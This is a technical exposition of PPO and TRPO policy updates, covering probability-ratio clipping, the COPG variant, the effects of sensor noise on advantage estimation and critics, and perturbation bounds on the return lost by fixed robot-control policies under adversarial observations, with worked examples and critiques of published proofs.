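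Average KL can stay small despite such ratios. When Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO on Humanoid with tuned settings, the maximum ratio was consistently above 1 + c, but the mean KL between successive policies compared well with the limit of 0.07 they used for TRPO. Both can happen because, for Gaussian policies whose spreads do not change, log w is itself Gaussian, with mean −KL and variance 2·KL. A KL of 0.02 in every state would put about 31 per cent of the ratios outside 0.8 to 1.2. At that KL, however, the log of a ratio of 4 would be seven standard deviations from the mean, so the maxima that Wang and colleagues measured suggest that the policy changed far more in some states than in others.

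Xie and colleagues found a more serious failure in deeper networks. They recorded the average of |w − 1| over a batch and took its largest value during training on six MuJoCo tasks. With three-layer policy networks, it was between 0.16 and 0.23 on four tasks but above 2,500 on the other two. With seven layers and the same settings, it was between 113 and 4,019 on all six, and PPO's returns fell on every task, in one case from 5,323 to 1,003. These averages cannot be estimates of total variation, because the true average of |w − 1| can never exceed 2. Probably the deeper networks had learned to give very high density to the particular actions in the batch. (Xie and colleagues also attribute ratios as high as 40 to Wang and colleagues, but the 40 in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* is a KL divergence, measured with c = 0.6.)

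Researchers disagree about how much of PPO's stability comes from clipping. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores on each task so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping with c = 0.2 scored 0.82, the best KL penalty 0.74, and an objective with neither −0.39. They searched over c and the penalty settings but kept the other settings fixed, so they did not tune the learning rate for the unclipped version. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) reports that, with a small learning rate, PPO without clipping kept the mean KL small on all eight MuJoCo tasks tested. Clipping seems to allow larger or more numerous steps than would otherwise be safe, but its effect also depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs.

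Several alternatives act on the ratios more directly. For a good action with w = 1.5 and c = 0.2, the PPO objective is flat in w. Wang and colleagues gave one variant a slope of −0.3 there, which pulls the ratio back. Xie and colleagues subtract a squared penalty, |Â|(w − 1)²/(2c), which makes the slope −1.5. Their method kept the average of |w − 1| below 0.2 on all six tasks. It earned higher returns than PPO on every task with seven-layer networks, but PPO earned more on three of them with three-layer networks, so tighter control of the ratios does not always improve the return. Sun and colleagues dropped clipping and ended the epochs once the average of |w − 1| passed 0.25. This clearly beat PPO on four tasks, including Ant and Humanoid, with five runs of each.

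Recent convergence proofs do not turn clipping into a trust region. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) bounds the share of actions whose ratios leave the interval:

P(|w − 1| ≥ c) ≤ 2·TV/c ≤ √(2·KL)/c

This inequality shows that a small policy change causes little clipping, but not that clipping keeps the change small. The bound is also loose. At a KL divergence of 0.01, it allows up to 71 per cent of the ratios to leave the interval, compared with about 15 per cent that do so for a Gaussian policy with unchanged spread.

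*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) bounds the error in the clipped gradient by the distance the parameters have moved, the deviation of the ratio and an extra term for clipped samples. The proof assumes that the gradient of log π′ is bounded, which does not hold for an ordinary Gaussian policy. The gradient in its lemma is zero whenever the ratio is outside the interval, whatever the sign of the advantage. It therefore omits the corrections that PPO's minimum preserves and that Wang and colleagues found essential in practice.

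### Clipping the log-probability instead

Markowitz and Staley (2023), in *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization*, kept PPO's clipping but replaced the probability ratio with the log-probability of the ordinary policy gradient. Their *clipped-objective policy gradient* (COPG) maximises

average over t of min( Âₜ · log π′(aₜ | sₜ), Âₜ · log[ clip(wₜ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · π(aₜ | sₜ) ] )

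Since log π′ = log w + log π, and π stays fixed during an update, this amounts to replacing w with log w. The logarithm preserves order, so COPG clips the same samples as PPO.

For each sample that remains, PPO's gradient is Â · w · ∇log π′ and COPG's is Â · ∇log π′, so COPG's gradient is 1/w, or π_old/π_new, times PPO's. Both algorithms take the same first step on each batch, but their steps differ afterwards. The table shows the size of the multiplier on ∇log π′ for an advantage of +1 or −1.

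| Ratio w | Advantage | PPO | COPG | COPG's step compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | +1 | 1.1 | 1 | smaller, towards a good action |
| 0.9 | −1 | 0.9 | 1 | larger, away from a bad action |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 1 | larger, towards a good action |
| 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 1 | smaller, away from a bad action |
| 1.5 | +1 | 0 | 0 | none in either |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | none in either |

Markowitz and Staley give the ratio of the two gradients as 1/(1 ± c) when clipping is active. This appears to be a mistake, because the clipped terms of both objectives are constants during the update, so both gradients are zero and their ratio is undefined. The value 1/(1 ± c) is the limit as w approaches the edge of the interval from inside. The error does not affect the algorithm, because a program computes COPG's gradient directly from its objective.

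By "pessimism", Markowitz and Staley mean that COPG, on average, takes smaller steps than PPO towards good actions and larger steps away from bad ones. This holds when good actions become more probable and bad ones less, as they usually do during an update and as at ratios of 1.1 and 0.9 in the table. When a ratio moves the wrong way, the difference between the methods reverses and can be larger. Clipping keeps their multipliers within 25 per cent of each other when the ratio moves the right way, but for a good action at a ratio of 0.5, COPG's multiplier is twice PPO's. The average therefore depends on how often and how far ratios move the wrong way. Markowitz and Staley offer an intuitive argument and do not measure this.

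COPG is not a lower bound on PPO's objective either. Measured from the start of an update, a sample contributes Â(w − 1) to PPO's unclipped objective and Â log w to COPG's. Since log w is never greater than w − 1, COPG's value is lower for good actions and higher for bad ones. At w = 0.8 and an advantage of −1, PPO's objective has risen by 0.20 and COPG's by 0.22. The logarithm also makes clipping more important. Without clipping, COPG's objective would grow without limit as a bad action's probability approached zero, whereas PPO's could rise by at most 1 for an advantage of −1.

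Markowitz and Staley expected that smaller steps towards good actions would keep the policy from settling too early on one way of acting. They tested this by measuring *entropy*, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many actions. COPG's entropy was consistently higher than PPO's on the MuJoCo tasks and typically higher in their other experiments. This agrees with their explanation but does not show that higher entropy caused the better returns. They could have tested that by training PPO with an added reward for entropy, adjusted so that its entropy matched COPG's.

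The experiments ran COPG with settings that earlier work had established for PPO, so any advantage from tuning probably went to PPO. On MuJoCo, COPG reached higher final returns and trained more stably. In Safety Gym, two kinds of robot had to navigate randomly placed obstacles to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. COPG beat PPO on all six combinations of robot and task and did about as well as TRPO or slightly better. When the robots also had to halve a measure of their collisions and other errors, COPG met this limit about as quickly as PPO and TRPO, and it earned more reward than PPO.

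COPG also did much better than PPO and TRPO on MT10, a Meta-World benchmark in which one policy controls a robot arm in ten manipulation tasks, each with 50 variations. COPG's final performance was similar to or slightly better than that of Soft Actor-Critic, a method that reuses old data, but COPG needed more samples. Each experiment used only five random seeds, or three for Meta-World, so small differences may be due to chance. Schulman and colleagues mentioned in the PPO paper that clipping in log space performed no better, but they gave no formula, and their version may have differed from COPG.

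Markowitz and Staley did not test COPG with perturbed observations. The random obstacles in Safety Gym change the true state, and the robot observes them correctly. Higher entropy could help because a wider distribution of torques changes less when its mean moves. In the toy controller, doubling the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the total variation caused by an observation error of 0.05 from 0.79 to 0.47. The wider distribution gives no protection if the robot always applies the mean torque after training, and COPG's objective does not make the mean less sensitive to the observation.

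## How observation noise enters training

If a robot's sensors are noisy during training, the errors affect the policy gradient in several ways, because TRPO and PPO use each recorded observation to choose an action, estimate its advantage and compute its probability ratio. Let o be the observation that the policy receives in place of the true state s. One iteration of PPO runs as follows.

1. The policy draws torques a from π(· | o), and the simulator computes the reward and the next state from a and the true s.
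2. The program stores o, a, the reward and the probability density π(a | o).
3. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the value V(o).
4. The program combines rewards and values into an advantage estimate Â for each step.
5. In every epoch, the program recomputes the density of a and divides it by the stored one. This gives the ratio π′(a | o)/π(a | o) for the clipped objective.

TRPO usually shares the first four steps and then takes its single step within the KL limit.

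### What a policy learns from noisy readings

Random noise that depends only on the current state can be treated as part of the policy. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*, define a "merged" policy

π_N(a | s) = Σₒ N(o | s) π(a | o)

where N(o | s) is the probability that the sensors report o in state s. They prove that the value of π under noise equals the value of π_N with true observations. For the toy controller, Gaussian sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in the tilt adds as much variation to the torque as the policy's own 0.2, so the merged policy's standard deviation is about 0.28.

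Training therefore raises the return under noise, and the policy that does best under noise may not be the best one for true observations. Suppose the ideal torque is 10 times the tilt, the cost grows with the square of the torque error, and the tilt varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, the best factor to apply to the measured tilt is 10 × 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.02²), or about 8.6. If the noise is 0.05, the best factor is 5. A controller with a factor of 5 is half as sensitive to sensor errors as one with a factor of 10, but it applies only half the ideal torque when the readings are correct.

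The policy gradient needs no correction for observation noise if it uses the actual returns. The log-probability of an episode is a sum of terms for the sensors, the physics and the policy, and only the policy's terms depend on the parameters θ. Azizzadenesheli, Yue and Anandkumar (2018) derive the usual formula this way in *Policy Gradient in Partially Observable Environments*, with ∇log π(a | o) in place of ∇log π(a | s). Observation noise causes difficulties when the training program tries to reduce the high variance of this gradient estimate.

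### Baselines from a noisy observation

The value estimate that the program subtracts from the return is an example of a *baseline* b(o). A baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, because

E[ b(o) ∇log π(a | o) ] = b(o) ∇ Σₐ π(a | o) = b(o) ∇1 = 0

where the average is over actions drawn from π(· | o). The argument works for any function that does not depend on the action, however wrong it is. A critic that receives a faulty reading therefore causes no bias when the program uses its output only as a baseline.

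Observation noise in the baseline adds variance to the advantage estimates. Suppose a robot's value falls by 2 for every 0.01 of tilt. A sensor error of 0.02 then moves the baseline by 4, which is more than the advantage of 3 that the firmer ankle push had in the earlier example. A single sample can therefore make the good push look bad, although the errors cancel over many samples. Most PPO programs also rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. If the true advantages have a standard deviation of 3 and the baseline errors are independent with a standard deviation of 4, the combined standard deviation is 5. Rescaling then shrinks the true advantages to 60 per cent of the size they would have without the errors.

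### Generalized advantage estimation

Even a perfect baseline does not remove the randomness of later torques from the return. The program can avoid much of it by *bootstrapping*, which means replacing later rewards with the critic's estimate of them. The one-step version is the *temporal-difference error*

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

(δ without a subscript is still TRPO's KL limit.) *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues introduced in 2015, combines the errors of all later steps:

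Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ is between 0 and 1. Only the one-step error remains at λ = 0, while the intermediate values cancel at λ = 1, leaving the observed discounted return minus V(oₜ). The PPO experiments on MuJoCo used λ = 0.95.

Bootstrapping from a noisy observation can cause bias, because V(oₜ₊₁) depends on where the action led. Suppose a robot is equally often in a steady posture worth 90 and an unsteady one worth 70, and its sensor reports the right posture 80 per cent of the time. A critic trained on these reports learns the average value for each, 86 after "steady" and 74 after "unsteady". Its average output is then 83.6 when the robot is actually steady and 76.4 when it is unsteady. Restoring steadiness therefore raises the critic's average output by only 7.2, although the true value rises by 20. If a corrective push always works but reduces immediate reward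 by 10, its true gain is about 10, ignoring discounting, but the one-step estimate is −2.8. More data would not remove this bias, because the critic has already learned the correct average for each report.

Noise can also make the critic difficult to train, because *temporal-difference learning* moves V(oₜ) towards rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁), so both the input and the target contain sensor errors. Sun and colleagues prove that critics linear in their inputs converge under noise, but their proof requires a second matrix condition besides the usual one. This second condition is not necessary for convergence, because without noise the second matrix is zero and fails the condition, yet the method still converges. PPO programs commonly train the critic on Âₜ + V(oₜ), which also bootstraps from later value estimates unless λ = 1.

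### How value errors add up

We can calculate exactly how much variance the critic's errors add to GAE if the critic's output at each step is the correct value plus an error eₜ, where the errors are independent with mean 0 and variance v.

1. The error eₜ enters Âₜ only through the term −V(oₜ), so its weight is −1.
2. A later error eₜ₊ₖ enters twice. The temporal-difference error of the step before gives it the weight γ(γλ)ᵏ⁻¹, and that of its own step gives it −(γλ)ᵏ.
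3. The two weights add up to γ(1 − λ)(γλ)ᵏ⁻¹.
4. Squaring the weights and summing over all k gives a variance of

v[ 1 + γ²(1 − λ)²/(1 − γ²λ²) ]

With γ = 0.99, the variance is 1.98v for λ = 0, 1.02v for λ = 0.95 and v for λ = 1. The usual setting of λ = 0.95 therefore removes almost all the extra variance that independent errors would add through bootstrapping.

If a constant sensor bias instead shifts the critic's output by the same e at every step, the errors partly cancel, and the total error in Âₜ is −e(1 − γ)/(1 − γλ). The table compares the two cases at γ = 0.99, with v denoting the variance of a single error.

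| λ | Independent errors | Same error at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98v | 0.0001v |
| 0.95 | 1.02v | 0.028v |
| 1 | v | v |

A real sensor with slow drift would fall between the columns, so the best λ depends on how long its errors last. The table omits the randomness of the rewards, which generally adds more variance as λ rises. It also omits the bias from the posture example, where the critic's errors had a different average in each posture.

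### When actions and ratios use different observations

The probability ratio is correct if the program evaluates both densities at the stored noisy observation o, because then every ratio is 1 when an update begins. A program can easily break this rule by accident if it adds noise just before calling the policy but stores the true state s. It then draws a from π(· | o) but later computes π′(a | s)/π(a | o), which may not be 1 when the update begins.

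Suppose the noise moves the mean torque by 0.2 standard deviations, and a recorded torque is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean for o and 1 above the mean for s. Its ratio is exp((1.2² − 1²)/2), or about 1.25, which is outside PPO's clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.2 before the policy has changed. With one torque, about 31 per cent of the ratios start outside the interval. If every torque's mean moves by 0.2 standard deviations, the share rises to about 69 per cent for Walker2d's 6 torques and 82 per cent for Humanoid's 17. Good actions with ratios above 1.2 and bad actions with ratios below 0.8 then contribute nothing to the first gradient step.

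The average of the mismatched ratios is still 1. Without clipping, the objective would be a valid estimate for a policy that receives true states, based on actions that a noisy policy chose. Clipping handles the ratios as if they were policy changes and discards many of the samples.

Evaluating both densities at s causes a problem that is harder to notice, because all the ratios start at 1. The actions did not come from π(· | s), so subtracting a baseline can bias the gradient. For a Gaussian policy, the gradient of log π(a | s) with respect to the mean torque averages (μₒ − μₛ)/σ² instead of zero, where μₒ and μₛ are the mean torques at o and s. With a constant sensor bias, an otherwise harmless error in the baseline steadily shifts the mean torque. Storing the exact input the policy received, after any normalisation, avoids both mistakes.

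The size of the update that TRPO's KL limit allows also depends on which observations the program stores. At a constant tilt of 0.05, an average KL of 0.01 allowed the toy controller's factor to rise from 10 to about 10.57. If the sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average squared reading doubles, and the factor can rise only to 10.4. Noise makes TRPO's updates smaller because the KL is averaged over readings on either side of the true state.

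### Stochastic variance-reduced policy gradients

GAE reduces the variance within an episode. *Stochastic variance-reduced policy gradient* (SVRPG), which Papini and colleagues introduced in 2018, reduces the variance between small batches. The program first estimates the gradient G̃ precisely, using many episodes from a snapshot of the policy with parameters θ̃. For the next few updates it collects only a small batch each time, and uses

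g = G̃ + average over episodes τ of [ g(τ, θ) − W(τ) g(τ, θ̃) ]

Here g(τ, θ) is the gradient estimate from one episode. The weight W(τ) is the probability of the episode's actions under the snapshot divided by their probability under the current policy. While θ is close to θ̃, the two gradients in the brackets are nearly equal, so most of the random variation from the episode cancels. SRVR-PG, a successor by Xu, Gao and Gu, uses the previous update as its reference instead of a distant snapshot. Ordinary policy gradients need on the order of 1/η² episodes to reach a point where the expected squared gradient is below a small number η. In theory, SVRPG reduces this to 1/η^(5/3) and SRVR-PG to 1/η^(3/2), under assumptions that include a limit on the variance of W.

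Sensor noise should cancel in the brackets as well, since both gradients use the same readings. This does not remove the noise in G̃ or recover the information that the sensors lost. Storing the wrong observation would be much more damaging than in PPO, because W multiplies the ratios of a whole episode. A mismatch of 0.2 standard deviations in one torque, repeated over 100 steps, gives log W a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2 before the policy changes. The median weight is then about 0.14 instead of 1. Papini and colleagues and Xu and colleagues tested their methods on ordinary control tasks with true observations, so their results show how quickly the methods learn but not how well they work with noisy sensors.

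### TRPO and PPO with partial observations

A robot that receives random noisy readings faces a partially observable MDP. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues point out that methods designed for ordinary MDPs can produce arbitrarily bad policies in such problems. However, the TRPO bound still holds if the noise depends only on the current state and the policy has no memory, because the theorem then applies to the merged policies, which average each policy's action probabilities over the readings. Averaging cannot increase the distance between two distributions, so the KL divergence between the merged policies in any state is at most the largest KL divergence between π and π′ over the readings, though the bound is no stronger than before.

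This version of the theorem needs advantages that depend on the true state, which a critic with noisy inputs cannot compute. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues define an advantage from observations alone:

- V(oₜ, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁) is the average return from step t, given the current observation and the previous observation and action.
- Q(oₜ₊₁, aₜ, oₜ) is the average return from step t, given the current observation and action and the next observation.
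- The advantage is Q(oₜ₊₁, aₜ, oₜ) − V(oₜ, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁).

This Q equals the reward plus γ times the next V, so the identity that TRPO's bound starts from also holds for this advantage. In the paper, the expected reward depends only on o and a, but a robot's reward usually depends on s. Using the recorded rewards instead of their averages preserves the identity.

The extra inputs also remove the bias of one-step bootstrapping, provided the critic is exact. The factor ∇log π(aₜ | oₜ) depends only on aₜ and oₜ, so replacing the later return with its average given oₜ₊₁, aₜ and oₜ does not change the average of the product. In the posture example, the critic's inputs would show that the robot had just made a push that always works, so the critic would output 90 whatever the sensor reading. This critic is a harder function to learn, with 17 + 6 + 17 = 40 inputs instead of 17 for Walker2d.

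Azizzadenesheli and colleagues use this advantage to derive generalized versions of TRPO and PPO, called GTRPO and GPPO, and prove that GTRPO's updates never lower the expected return. *Trust Region Policy Optimization for POMDPs* (2019) describes GTRPO as an extension to episodic tasks and policies without memory, where earlier guarantees did not apply. As with TRPO, the guarantee covers only the theoretical procedure.

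As printed, the surrogate objective for GTRPO evaluates a new action aₜ′ together with the observation oₜ₊₁ that followed the old action. Implementing this literally would credit the new action with a next state it didn't cause. Keeping the recorded action and weighting it by its probability ratio, as TRPO does, avoids this.

### Memory, and critics that receive the true state

A policy without memory must act on one reading at a time, although several readings together can provide much more information. If the tilt stays constant, averaging four independent readings reduces the error from 0.02 to 0.01. Averaging does not remove a constant sensor bias, and a moving robot's old readings soon go out of date. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues add memory to their theory by treating a stretch of history as a single observation, so the results for policies without memory still apply. The number of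 inputs grows quickly with the length of the history, and just four Walker2d observations contain 68 entries. Finding the best history-dependent policy is also extremely hard in general, and for infinite horizons it is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

Many programs use a *recurrent network*, which carries a learned summary of past observations from step to step. Changing the parameters changes this summary as well as the action probabilities, so PPO must recompute each ratio from the same sequence of received observations. Small parameter changes can therefore cause large policy changes, which makes the update limits of TRPO and PPO more useful but also harder to satisfy.

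During training in simulation, the critic can receive the true state even though the policy does not. The baseline V(s) causes no bias because, once o is known, the action does not depend on s. Bootstrapping from the next true state also causes no bias if the policy has no memory, the noise depends only on the current state, and V(s) is the exact value of the merged policy. In the posture example, this critic would give the restored steadiness its full value of 20. If the policy has a memory, the future also depends on its contents, so the critic needs both the state and the memory.

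OpenAI used this arrangement in 2018 to train a robot hand to turn a block with PPO. The recurrent policy received noisy readings, while the critic also received noiseless ones from the simulator. The critic is used only during training, so the robot can run without access to the true state. A better critic makes the gradient more accurate, but the policy still has to act on its own readings.

### Experiments with noise during training

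In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, an early test that includes TRPO, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) added Gaussian noise to the observations and delayed the effects of the actions in one group of tasks. Recurrent policies could find better solutions than policies without memory on their partially observable tasks, but were harder to train. Because the noise and the delay were applied together, the results do not show how much of the difficulty was due to noise.

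Sun and colleagues also changed only the observations, but they tested other algorithms. They compared DQN, which estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value, with C51 and QRDQN, which predict a distribution of returns for each action. For continuous torques, they compared Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) with DAC, a version of SAC with a C51 critic. They perturbed the observations throughout training, with either Gaussian noise or a gradient-based attack, and divided the final return by the return after training without noise.

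| Task | Perturbation during training | Ordinary critic | Distributional critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 | DQN 28.6% | C51 47.3% |
| MountainCar | Gaussian, 0.0125 | DQN 32.4% | QRDQN 79.0% |
| Breakout | Gaussian, 0.05 | DQN about 0% | C51 88.7% |
| Ant | attack, ε = 0.02 | SAC about 0% | DAC 74.0% |
| HumanoidStandup | attack, ε = 0.1 | SAC 81.7% | DAC 87.1% |

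SAC lost almost all of its return on Ant when trained with a perturbation budget of 0.02, far below the 0.15 typical in tests of finished Ant policies. The two budgets may be scaled differently, but the comparison suggests that training can fail at perturbations much smaller than those used to test finished policies. Some noise may also help training. C51 reached 146.5 per cent of its noise-free return on Breakout when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. Sun and colleagues attribute this gain to better exploration, but they ran Breakout only three times, so it could also be due to chance.

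They attribute the difference between the critics to the gradient of a squared error with respect to the critic's inputs, which grows with the size of the error. C51's loss has a bounded gradient, however large the noise. PPO's critic usually minimises a squared error, so it probably has the same weakness, but the consequences should be milder than for DQN because PPO's critic does not choose the actions.

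*Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) combined noise with missing sensors. The simulated robots received either only positions and angles or only velocities, with Gaussian noise on both the observations and the rewards. The paper's method, CaDiff, extends an existing algorithm, here SAC, with a recurrent network and a *diffusion model*, which learns to remove noise step by step. CaDiff beat plain SAC by at least 14 per cent on all six tasks, but each update took about 200 milliseconds instead of 25. The table shows CaDiff's returns at each noise scale, using the best of three denoising settings for each.

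| Task and sensors | Noise scale 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, positions | 214 | 24 | 26 |
| Hopper, velocities | 183 | 50 | 49 |
| Walker, positions | 285 | 34 | 36 |
| Walker, velocities | 65 | 65 | 62 |
| Ant, positions | 791 | 789 | 648 |
| Ant, velocities | 574 | 615 | 538 |

On Hopper and on Walker with positions, CaDiff lost 73 to 89 per cent of its return between noise scales 0.1 and 0.5. Li and colleagues conclude that CaDiff remains stable under strong noise because returns changed little between scales 0.5 and 1, but on these tasks the return was already too low to fall much further. On Ant, CaDiff kept most of its return, perhaps because a four-legged robot does not fall over as easily.

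Neither study trained TRPO or PPO, so the percentages cannot be used as estimates for either algorithm. Both studies also report returns earned under the same kind of noise as in training. A low percentage may therefore mean that the policy learned badly, or that it learned well but acted on wrong observations. Testing each trained policy with and without noise would help distinguish these explanations.

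## How much return a fixed policy can lose when its observations are perturbed

The policy π stays fixed after training, and an adversary ν can lower its return only by replacing true states s with permitted observations from B(s). A *perturbation bound* is an upper limit on this loss. Zhang and colleagues proved one by reusing an inequality that Achiam and colleagues derived for constrained policy optimisation. Their bound depends on how much the policy's action probabilities differ between s and a permitted observation ŝ, a difference that neither TRPO's KL limit nor PPO's clip range controls.

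### From an update to a perturbation

As with random sensor noise, a fixed policy under a fixed adversary is equivalent to a merged policy that receives true observations:

π_ν(a | s) = π(a | ν(s))

The loss is then the difference between the natural returns of two policies in one MDP. Update bounds also compare two policies this way, but their second policy is the one produced by training. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace that policy with the perturbed one. Let V(s) and V_ν(s) be the values without and with the adversary, and let R_max be the largest absolute reward.

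1. The inequality behind constrained policy optimisation holds for any two policies and contains a freely chosen function of the state. Choosing the old policy's value function gives a bound in terms of advantages. Zhang and colleagues set the function to 0, which leaves the rewards themselves.
2. One term of the inequality covers the change in immediate reward in the states that π visits. In any state, this change is at most R_max · Σ|π(a | s) − π_ν(a | s)|, which equals 2R_max times the total variation distance.
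3. The other term covers the change in which states the policy visits. It is at most 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² times the total variation distance.
4. Taking the largest distance over all states and all permitted observations makes the result valid for every adversary, including the worst.

The bound is

maxₛ [ V(s) − V_ν(s) ] ≤ α · maxₛ max_ŝ TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]R_max

The printed α appears to be slightly too small. The term in step 2 is an average over visited states, and the proof omits the factor of 1/(1 − γ) needed to convert it to a discounted sum. Including the factor gives α = 2R_max/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 with rewards between −1 and 1, this is 20,000 instead of 19,802.

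An example shows that the larger constant is necessary. A robot earns 1 per step while it is upright and −1 per step forever after it falls. With true observations it never makes the move that causes a fall, but when the adversary shows it a particular false posture, it makes that move with probability τ. The total variation distance is τ, and the loss from the upright state is 2τ/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − τ))]. For τ = 0.00001 the loss is 0.1998, which exceeds the printed bound of 0.1980.

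### What the bound is worth at γ = 0.99

With rewards between −1 and 1, every discounted return is between −100 and 100, so no loss can exceed 200. The bound is therefore informative only when the largest distance is below 200/19,802, or about 0.01.

The coupling argument from TRPO's proof gives a formula that never exceeds 200. Let τ be the largest total variation distance. The two runs now follow the same policy, one with true and the other with perturbed observations. Their rewards at step *t* can differ only if the runs have already disagreed, which has a probability of at most 1 − (1 − τ)^(*t*+1), and the difference is then at most 2R_max. Adding these differences with weights γ^*t* gives

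loss ≤ 2τR_max/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − τ))]

The falling robot loses exactly this much return, so no bound that uses only τ, γ and R_max can be tighter. The table compares this bound with the straight-line bound at γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1.

| Largest total variation distance | Straight-line bound (α = 20,000) | Coupling bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 18.2 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 100.5 |
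| 0.1 | 2,000 | 183.5 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 198.0 |

Even at a distance of 0.01, the policy may lose half the possible range of returns. Tightening this bound takes more than better algebra. It requires using another property of the task, such as how easily the robot recovers from a mistake.

However, a large bound is not evidence of a large loss. If the adversary changes torques that hardly affect the robot's motion, the distance may be 0.5 and the loss close to zero.

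For a small problem with finitely many states, a program can calculate the worst loss exactly. Zhang and colleagues show that the adversary faces an ordinary MDP, in which its action is the observation it shows and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. For each state, the program computes the policy's expected reward plus discounted next value under every permitted observation, and keeps the lowest result. It repeats this sweep over the states, and each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so about 460 sweeps reduce the error a hundredfold at γ = 0.99. Hopper's observations have 11 continuous entries, so a program can't list all the states and permitted observations. Researchers attack the policy instead, but the loss an attack causes is only a lower bound on the worst loss.

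### Distances between Gaussian policies

For two Gaussian policies with the same standard deviation σ, whose means are a distance d apart, the total variation distance is exactly

2Φ(d/2σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The two densities cross halfway between the means, which is why d/2 appears. With several torques, d is the length of the vector of differences. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, give a full proof.

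For small d, the exact distance is about 0.40·d/σ. The corresponding lemma by Zhang and colleagues gives √(2/π)·d/σ, or about 0.80·d/σ, which is twice as large because the lemma integrates the absolute difference between the densities without the factor ½. The proof of their perturbation bound includes that factor, so combining the two results gives a valid bound that is twice as loose as necessary. The toy controller's mean torque fell by 0.5 with σ = 0.2, so the exact distance is 0.79. The lemma's approximation gives 1.99, although a total variation distance cannot exceed 1. The mistake hardly matters for the training penalty they base on this distance, because they tune the penalty's weight anyway.

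A distance of 0.01 corresponds to a shift in the mean of only 0.025 standard deviations. In the toy controller, a tilt error of 0.0005 produces this shift, compared with the error of 0.05 in the earlier example, which is 100 times larger.

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) states the bound in terms of KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality turns the right-hand side into √2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]R_max times the square root of the largest KL divergence between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ). At γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the constant is about 14,000, so the bound is informative only for KL divergences below about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the limit δ = 0.01 used in the TRPO experiments.

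None of these formulas helps with a robot that always applies the mean torque after training. Its policy is deterministic, so any change in torque, however small, gives a total variation distance of 1. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding Gaussian noise to the actions, but the bound then applies to the noisy policy.

When a deterministic policy chooses from a short list of actions, the distance is 0 if the perturbation leaves the choice unchanged and 1 otherwise. A policy whose choice never changes within the budget ε loses no return. Nie and colleagues guarantee this with a network that gives each action a score. If every observation entry changes by at most ε, every score changes by at most ε. The choice therefore stays the same if the best action's score leads by 2ε. For example, a lead of 0.2 protects the choice against any budget up to 0.1. The guarantee requires such a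 lead in every state.

For ordinary networks, *convex relaxation* replaces each nonlinear unit with simpler upper and lower limits and calculates how far the output could move. Zhang and colleagues used it on Atari games to measure the share of actions it could certify as unchanged by any perturbation of at most 1/255 per pixel. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the certified share was zero for an ordinary DQN, and an attack reduced the network's score from 21 to −21. The share was also zero for one DQN trained with a robustness penalty, but this network kept its score of 21 under the same attack, so a missing certificate does not show that a policy is vulnerable.

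### Why small updates do not limit the loss

A policy's sensitivity to its observations can build up over many updates, even when each update is limited. For example, a policy might observe one number s and output a torque with mean ks and standard deviation σ = 0.5, where the average of s² is 1 and training starts at k = 0. Changing k by Δk gives an average KL divergence of (Δk)²/(2σ²) = 2(Δk)², so the limit δ = 0.01 allows k to rise by about 0.071 per update. If every update raises k by this amount, k is about 7 after a hundred updates.

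An observation error of 0.1 then moves the mean torque by 0.71. The KL divergence between the policy's action distributions at the true and perturbed observations is 1, a hundred times the limit on each update. The table shows how the policy changes during training, with the coupling bound again calculated for γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1.

| Updates | k | KL caused by an error of 0.1 | Total variation | Coupling bound on the loss |
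|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.0001 | 0.006 | 72 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 171 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 195 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 198 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 4 | 0.84 | 199.6 |

In general, m updates in the same direction followed by an observation error of size e give a KL divergence of

m²δe²/E[s²]

The standard deviation σ cancels because a wider distribution makes the policy less sensitive to errors but also allows larger steps in k. If δ is reduced from 0.01 to 0.0001, k still reaches 7, but after a thousand updates instead of a hundred. PPO's clipping has the same limitation because it also doesn't account for perturbed observations.

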